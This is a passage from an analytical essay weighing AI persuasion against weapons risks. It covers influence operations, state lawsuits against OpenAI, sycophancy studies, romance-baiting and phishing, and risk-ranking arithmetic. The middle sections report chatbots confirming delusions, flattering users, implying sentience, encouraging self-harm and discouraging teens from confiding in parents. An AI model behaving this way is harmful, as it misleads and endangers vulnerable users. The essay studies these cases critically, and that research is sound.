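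Evidence that doesn't depend on detecting an operation while it is running is therefore more useful. Eady and colleagues looked at what users received and found no measurable effect. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that had copied the websites of Western newspapers, also cast doubt on the influence of such operations. The historian Thomas Rid, who studied the files in 2024, found that the firm exaggerated its success to its funders and even presented Western reports exposing it as proof of its influence. Dark Clark's operators padded their reports too. An agency that keeps paying for operations may therefore have poor evidence that they work.

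Romania's 2024 presidential election is perhaps the most likely case of a successful influence operation. In November Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round with 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence services described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok and suggested that Russia was involved, and the constitutional court annulled the election. Journalists later reported that a mainstream Romanian party had paid for part of the campaign, apparently for its own purposes. When Romania voted again in May 2025 without Georgescu on the ballot, another nationalist won 41% in the first round. Many Romanians evidently wanted such a candidate, so the TikTok campaign may have done more to make Georgescu known than to change voters' politics.

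The first view fits most operations that depend on fake accounts, since several kinds of evidence indicate that few people pay attention to them. The second is harder to dismiss for operations that work through real journalists, researchers or influencers, who bring their own audiences and may not know whom they are helping. Platforms could roughly estimate how many fake accounts go unnoticed by investigating a random sample of politically active accounts instead of only those that someone has reported, but this wouldn't identify real researchers who hide who employs them.

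## Harm to single people through conversation

Studies of broadcasts, campaigns and fake accounts measure influence on large audiences. But words can also do serious harm by changing one person's mind, for example when a chatbot encourages someone who is thinking of suicide or a fraudster persuades someone to hand over their savings.

### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share lawyers, so long passages are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company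 of making ChatGPT flattering and seemingly emotional so that users would depend on it. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*).

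OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, though no system can be perfect. Its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), also offers to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company told reporters that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That is reassuring about most teenagers, but a few could still be spending whole nights on it.

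The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers, so they may be able to win by showing that its safety claims were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Families who have sued over a death face the harder task of proving that it did.

### How often such conversations happen

The best data come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. If these rates still hold, a billion weekly users would include 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million who may be planning suicide.

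OpenAI warns that the estimates are sensitive to how it measures such rare events. Suppose that 500 in every million users are psychotic or manic, and that a program detects 400 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. It would flag about 900 people in every million, and more than half of them would be neither psychotic nor manic.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In American government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with a billion users will have many who are suicidal.

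Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking at both Claude's behaviour and the user's state. In 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, Claude did something that could seriously distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Some users ended relationships or sent angry messages to supposed conspirators, and most still held their belief when the chat ended.

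Both companies studied their own products, and outsiders can't check the conversations. Sharma and colleagues think their figure for actual distortion is too low, because people who realise later that they were wrong may never return to tell the chatbot.

### When the chatbot agrees

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As Barnes warned, it comes partly from training on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. In the conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, Claude confirmed suspicions the user had raised more often than it invented facts, which was rare. The user then built a larger theory on the confirmation.

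A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people with true statements. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are spying on him. Of ten facts, three each double the odds of spying and seven each halve them. All ten together would lower his estimate to 0.7%. If the chatbot mentions only the three that fit his suspicion, and he takes them for a fair summary, his estimate rises to 47%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even perfectly rational users can spiral into false beliefs this way. In that model, forcing the chatbot to be factual reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

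*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21%. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it otherwise would have. When users revealed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One user died by suicide during a conversation. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts about others, 17% and a third of cases.

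The study included these 19 people because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often chatbots calm people down. Most of the chats were also with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a very different result for ordinary decisions. They gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Apparently, even one-sided advice included enough new points to moderate their views. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot had a smaller moderating effect but still didn't push people apart. Of 249 experts who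 had predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to make people more extreme.

This is good evidence that sycophancy does little harm to most people's everyday choices, but weak evidence about vulnerable users. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 1,500 would include about one person with signs of psychosis or mania, and nobody in the experiment talked to the chatbot about the same fear for weeks.

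### Did the chatbot cause it?

Someone who is becoming psychotic may spend hours with a chatbot because of the illness. Patients have also long worked new technology into their delusions, so a delusion about AI was not necessarily caused by AI. A 1919 paper, for example, described people who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

Chat logs from individual cases can show who first raised an idea and whether the chatbot urged the person to get help, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Researchers need a comparison group to estimate that. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 updates reduced replies that fell short of its own standards by 65 to 80%. If it gave the next such update to a random half of users a few weeks early, it could compare how many people in each half got worse.

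The same kind of study could detect benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Chatbots could therefore improve mental health on average and still contribute to some deaths.

Catching dangerous conversations early is hard because each message may look harmless. OpenAI calls recognising risks that become clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

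### Fraud

Fraudsters use conversation to harm people, and the losses can be measured in money. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, including about $6.6 billion to investment fraud. Many victims are too ashamed to report their losses, so the real total is probably higher. These figures don't show how much AI contributed, and reported losses to investment fraud had already more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

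Much of this fraud consists of text. In *romance-baiting*, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online for weeks, then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Most were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to write the messages. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, and senior staff then took the money. Language models could do most of the work of that 87%, and the gangs already use them widely. Full automation might free some forced workers, but it would leave police with fewer scam compounds to raid.

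Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win people's trust. For a week, 22 participants chatted with two partners they believed were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The test also covered only the friendly stage of the scam, and people may agree to a small request but refuse to hand over their savings. Popular safety filters didn't flag any of the romance-baiting conversations, since kind messages to lonely people are usually harmless.

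AI seems to match skilled humans at writing phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers phishing emails with a safe link. When a model had researched the recipients and written the email without help, 54% clicked. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12% clicked on the link in a generic phishing email. AI's advantage is that a model can research thousands of targets for less than an expert would charge for a few.

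*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes other results on AI phishing as mixed. Many studies don't measure clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion*, for example, participants knew the messages were simulated and said what they would do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, because testing the emails on unsuspecting targets would be unethical. People may be less careful when busy at work than in a survey about phishing.

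Low reply rates matter much less to a fraudster than to a political campaign. If a million texts cost $30,000, as in the earlier example, a gang would make a profit if a single victim lost $50,000.

### Advice to people in power

Some powerful people consult chatbots, but most of the evidence comes from what they choose to tell reporters. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. That October an American general in South Korea, William Taylor, said he was using AI to help make better decisions. The magazine *New Scientist* got firmer evidence through a freedom of information request, which produced the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that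 British members of parliament use AI to write speeches.

None of these examples shows that a model changed a decision, and most research on the subject doesn't involve people with power. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian laws, which tests the models but not the legislators they might advise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an online game in which participants act as city managers, make a forecast and can revise it after advice from an AI or a human expert. The game measures how much people rely on advice, but real city managers have staff and a budget, and could lose their jobs.

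We might expect experts to be harder to persuade than laypeople, but the evidence is mixed:

- *Political leaders.* Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. The two groups responded more similarly than political scientists usually assume.
- *Forecasters.* Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found that national security professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts worse.
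- *Doctors.* Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but even the best of them made many more mistakes when the machine was wrong. They were reading images, though, and a minister who has held a view on taxes for 20 years may believe it more firmly than a radiologist believes a reading of one scan.

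### Willing listeners and chosen ones

People in long conversations with a chatbot or a scammer are easier to influence than voters for several reasons. They keep coming back, so the persuader doesn't have to compete for their attention. Trust has weeks to grow, whereas the debaters and models in the survey experiments had only 14 minutes with people they didn't know. Nobody argues the other side, and scammers move their victims to private apps partly to make sure nobody does. The subject also comes up every day, unlike economic policy in Kalla's eight-week experiment.

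These advantages support the argument that a persuader could gain power through a few listeners, but the persuader would also have to choose the listeners and the outcome. Nobody did so in the delusion cases, where the chatbot mostly reinforced what the user already thought and wasn't leading them towards a plan of its own.

Scammers aim for a specific outcome, but they don't need any particular victim. They contact huge numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or wary. A method that works on one person in 1,000 can make a gang rich. If someone tried the same method on 20 chief executives, and each had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of falling for it, the chance of at least one success would be about 2% (1 − 0.999^20).

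Criminals can improve those odds by targeting employees who act on other people's instructions. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-generated fakes. The fraudsters only had to look like people whose instructions the employee normally followed, without winning an argument or building trust over months. The fraud therefore depended more on authority, like that of Richelieu's royal seal, than on persuasion.

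A leader who relies on a sycophantic chatbot would probably hear better reasons for what he already wanted to do. That could be dangerous if he wanted to start a war, and more so if his human advisers were afraid to disagree. But Conlon and Schwardmann's result suggests that even a flattering model's answers might include objections that frightened advisers would keep to themselves. A government could test this by asking officials which way they lean on routine decisions, letting a random half consult a model, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

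## Comparing persuasion with physical harm on one scale

It is already hard to compare a fraud that costs a company $25 million, a suicide after months of chatbot conversations and a stolen election. To rank them against a pandemic or a blackout, we need a common unit, and the ranking can depend on which unit we choose.

### Deaths and money

Deaths are the obvious unit for measuring the harm weapons do, but words usually kill indirectly, and the death certificate lists the more immediate cause. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper that falsely linked the MMR vaccine to autism. The share of two-year-olds in England who were vaccinated fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04. In 2012–13 more than 1,000 people caught measles around Swansea in Wales, and one man died. Persuasion kills almost nobody if we count only direct deaths, but counting every death in which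 a false belief played a part would mean including most wars.

Money is a good measure of the harm from fraud and cyberattacks, but comparing that harm with deaths requires converting dollars into lives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on one severity scale. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, so the scale's threshold for catastrophic deaths is about 130 times as high as its threshold for catastrophic financial losses.

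### Speed and reversibility

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by researchers and companies mostly from China, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to step in. Consequences depend on how many people the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

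Fast harm leaves people less time to respond, but if an estimate of the final damage already accounts for their response, adding a penalty for speed would count speed twice.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, and vaccination in England returned to 92% in 2012–13, about nine years after its lowest point. The belief was reversible on average, but children who missed their vaccinations in the meantime stayed at risk until they got them. A fair estimate would count the harm done before the belief was corrected, plus any harm that correcting it can't undo.

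### Cause, and what would have happened anyway

Investigators can often identify a pathogen or a piece of malicious code, though they may struggle to show that AI helped to make it. To show that persuasion caused harm, they need a comparison group that was less exposed to the message. The estimate that radio caused 10% of participation in the Rwandan genocide appeared 20 years after the killing, and it was possible only because hills had blocked the signal in some villages. A ranking by proven harm would therefore favour action on weapons and hacking even if persuasion did just as much damage.

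Some attacks belong under both persuasion and physical harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo persuaded trained scientists to join, and they made the sarin that its members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing at least 13 people. The attack depended on both the scientists' recruitment and their chemistry.

We also have to subtract what would have happened without AI. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post about the survey of 272 experts, the reader Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would barely change, Grilo suggested, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. This concern applies to both persuasion and physical harm, since propagandists already had human writers and people who wanted to make weapons already had textbooks.

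### A society's ability to decide for itself

Harm is hardest to put on a common scale when nobody dies or loses money. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) describes AI systems as information gatekeepers that select, rank and summarise what people learn, often obscuring its source. If a few gatekeepers controlled most of what citizens heard, elections could continue on schedule while voters lost much of their power to judge the government.

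Suppose a ruler uses AI propaganda to stay in office for an extra 20 years in a country of 50 million people, and kills no one. That is a billion person-years without a real say in government. If losing that say takes away 1% of the value of a year of life, the total loss is 10 million years of life. Counting each death as 40 lost years, that equals 250,000 deaths. If the figure is 0.1% instead, the loss equals 25,000 deaths. Experiments can't settle which percentage is right, because it depends on how much people should value governing themselves.

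Saeri and colleagues had the same problem. They put "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, at the same level as a million deaths, but acknowledged that it might be closer to 100 million. An expert who used the higher figure could reasonably rank propaganda above most weapons.

### Direct harm and added risk

Some persuasion does direct harm, as when a scammer empties someone's savings account. The larger claims are about persuasion as a risk factor, which makes another disaster more likely. To compare that with a weapon, we can multiply:

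**extra expected deaths = yearly chance of the disaster × fraction by which that chance rises × deaths if it happens**

In an invented example, AI creates a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that would kill one million people and would not otherwise happen. That gives 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, expected deaths a year. There is also a 0.5% yearly chance of a war that would kill ten million people. AI persuasion makes public judgement worse, which raises the chance of war by a fiftieth, from 0.5% to 0.51%. That adds 0.005 × 0.02 × 10,000,000, or another 1,000, expected deaths a year.

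The tie depends entirely on the fraction:

| Rise in the chance of war | New yearly chance | Extra expected deaths a year | Compared with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-hundredth | 0.501% | 100 | A tenth as many |
| A fiftieth | 0.51% | 1,000 | The same |
| A fifth | 0.6% | 10,000 | Ten times as many |

All three rows look plausible, but nobody has measured the fraction. Researchers can't estimate it directly from history because such wars are too rare. To detect a rise of a fiftieth in their frequency by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 39,000 wars from before the change and as many from after it. At one war every 200 years, that would take nearly eight million years of records for each period. Researchers would instead have to study the steps separately, such as how often leaders act on false reports or how much public anger limits their choices.

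The fraction could even be negative. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a public that reasoned better might start fewer wars. But worse judgement could make several disasters more likely at once. If there were five independent dangers the size of this war, raising the probability of each by one part in 250 would match the harm from the attack.

The 0.1% figure for the attack is also invented, though forecasters have estimated something similar. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the yearly chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of the world's population. For 2023 to 2030, it derives a chance of about 0.04% a year from the answers of superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, and 0.18% from those of only 14 biosecurity specialists. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million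 people, so the expected toll is at least 32,000 deaths a year on the lower estimate and 144,000 on the higher one.

These figures cover engineered pathogens from every source, with or without AI. If AI raised the risk by a fiftieth, it would add 640 to 2,880 expected deaths a year, a range that includes the 1,000 in the war example. The comparison therefore depends on a second poorly known fraction, the amount by which AI raises the risk from pathogens. Researchers are closer to estimating this one because they can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but they still have to guess how many novices would try to kill people.

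Even if expected deaths were equal, someone who cares most about human survival would give the pathogen higher priority, because a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity might go on to kill far more.

### How experts rank the risks

Misinformation ranks high in general surveys of global risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, based on the views of more than 1,300 people, ranks misinformation and disinformation second among global risks over the next two years and cyber insecurity sixth. It ranks "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over two years but fifth over ten. Misinformation ranked first a year earlier, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*.

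The philosopher Dan Williams has criticised such rankings since misinformation first came top in January 2024. Williams argues that misinformation, narrowly defined, is a small part of what most people read and mostly reaches those who already agree with it, and that if the term also covers selective and misleading claims, it is everywhere but hardly new. The psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues replied to such critics in *Nature* later that year. They pointed to the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election, which brought a crowd to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

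That example shows serious harm, but it doesn't justify ranking misinformation second. Ranking misinformation against armed conflict compares a possible cause with one of its effects, and respondents who think lies lead to wars may count the same deaths under both. The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. When the World Economic Forum asked for the single top risk for 2026, 18% chose economic confrontation, 14% chose state-based armed conflict (which includes civil wars and coups), and only 7% chose misinformation.

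The survey by Saeri and colleagues is more useful because it covers only AI and includes weapons. They ran it in three rounds in late 2025 and showed the experts one another's reasons between rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information, assuming organisations and governments take no new precautions. The 95% confidence intervals, 15.1 to 27.5% and 8.9 to 18.1%, overlap a little. Average severity ratings were almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5.

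This supports putting weapons first, but by less than the safety frameworks of some developers would suggest. There are several reasons for caution:

- *The categories don't match the question.* "False information" covers mistakes that AI spreads inadvertently. Deliberate propaganda is in another category, together with surveillance and censorship. A model's ability to persuade is in a third, "dangerous capabilities", which also includes hacking and weapons design. Biological weapons share a category with cyberattacks, so the survey can't rank either of them separately against manipulation.
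- *Money makes the top level easier to reach.* The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage. An attack ten times as costly would be on the threshold of a catastrophe even if nobody died.
- *The experts may be too worried.* They work on AI risk and rated only the risks they said they knew about. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

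The World Internet Conference names three areas as the most pressing now: crime and misuse, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems. It treats catastrophic risks as potentially far worse but less well understood. Its ranking therefore gives more weight to harm that has already happened, whereas a developer's framework is mostly about possible future harm. The Conference gives no probabilities and leaves out military uses.

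### Testing the word "underrated"

To call a risk underrated is to say that it gets too little attention for its size. Attention could mean money, researchers, tests or laws, and there seems to be no public count that sets persuasion beside biology and hacking on any of these. The survey by Saeri and colleagues offers a rough substitute, because the experts said both which risks they had expertise in and which three worried them most:

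| Risk | Claim expertise | Put it in their top three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 30.9% | 26.8% | 1.2 |
| Concentration of power | 29.4% | 23.5% | 1.3 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 35.3% | 22.1% | 1.6 |
| Loss of a shared reality | 41.2% | 21.6% | 1.9 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 44.1% | 21.6% | 2.0 |

A low ratio means a risk has few specialists relative to the worry it causes. By this measure, weapons and cyberattacks are the most neglected of the five risks, and disinformation is not especially neglected. But the experts were not a random sample of the field, and someone who studies fake news on social media may know little about long conversations with a chatbot.

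Many experiments have studied persuasion, but developers have made few commitments to act on the results. The EU's code covers manipulation. California's SB 53 has no category for it, but 28 American states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections by 2025, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Research funding can also disappear for political reasons, as when the US National Science Foundation cancelled many grants for research on misinformation in April 2025.

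News coverage is the easiest kind of attention to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to collect media reports of harm and danger from AI. The World Internet Conference gives totals of about 2,700 for 2024, 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. These range from fraud to disputed automated decisions, and they partly reflect what journalists like to write about. Deepfakes make good stories even when they have no effect. For example, a fake video before Ireland's 2025 presidential election announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, but she won with 63% of the vote.

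False content is prominent in public debate, but debate about catastrophic risk is much more about pathogens, hacking and loss of control than about persuasion. Within that second debate, Barnes and Amodei worry about years of reliance on a trusted assistant, not fake videos. Someone can consistently think that the public worries too much about deepfakes and that AI developers study people's long relationships with assistants too little.

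Where the next dollar should go depends on how much it would reduce each harm, which even a good count of attention wouldn't show. Suppose the attack and the added risk of war from persuasion each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and another $10 million would reduce the first by 1% and the second by 5%. The money would prevent 10 expected deaths if spent on countering the attack and 50 if spent on countering persuasion. If the percentages were reversed, the first use would be better. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much "pragmatic" precautions would help, and the experts thought these would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by weapons or cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what the precautions would cost or which ones would work.
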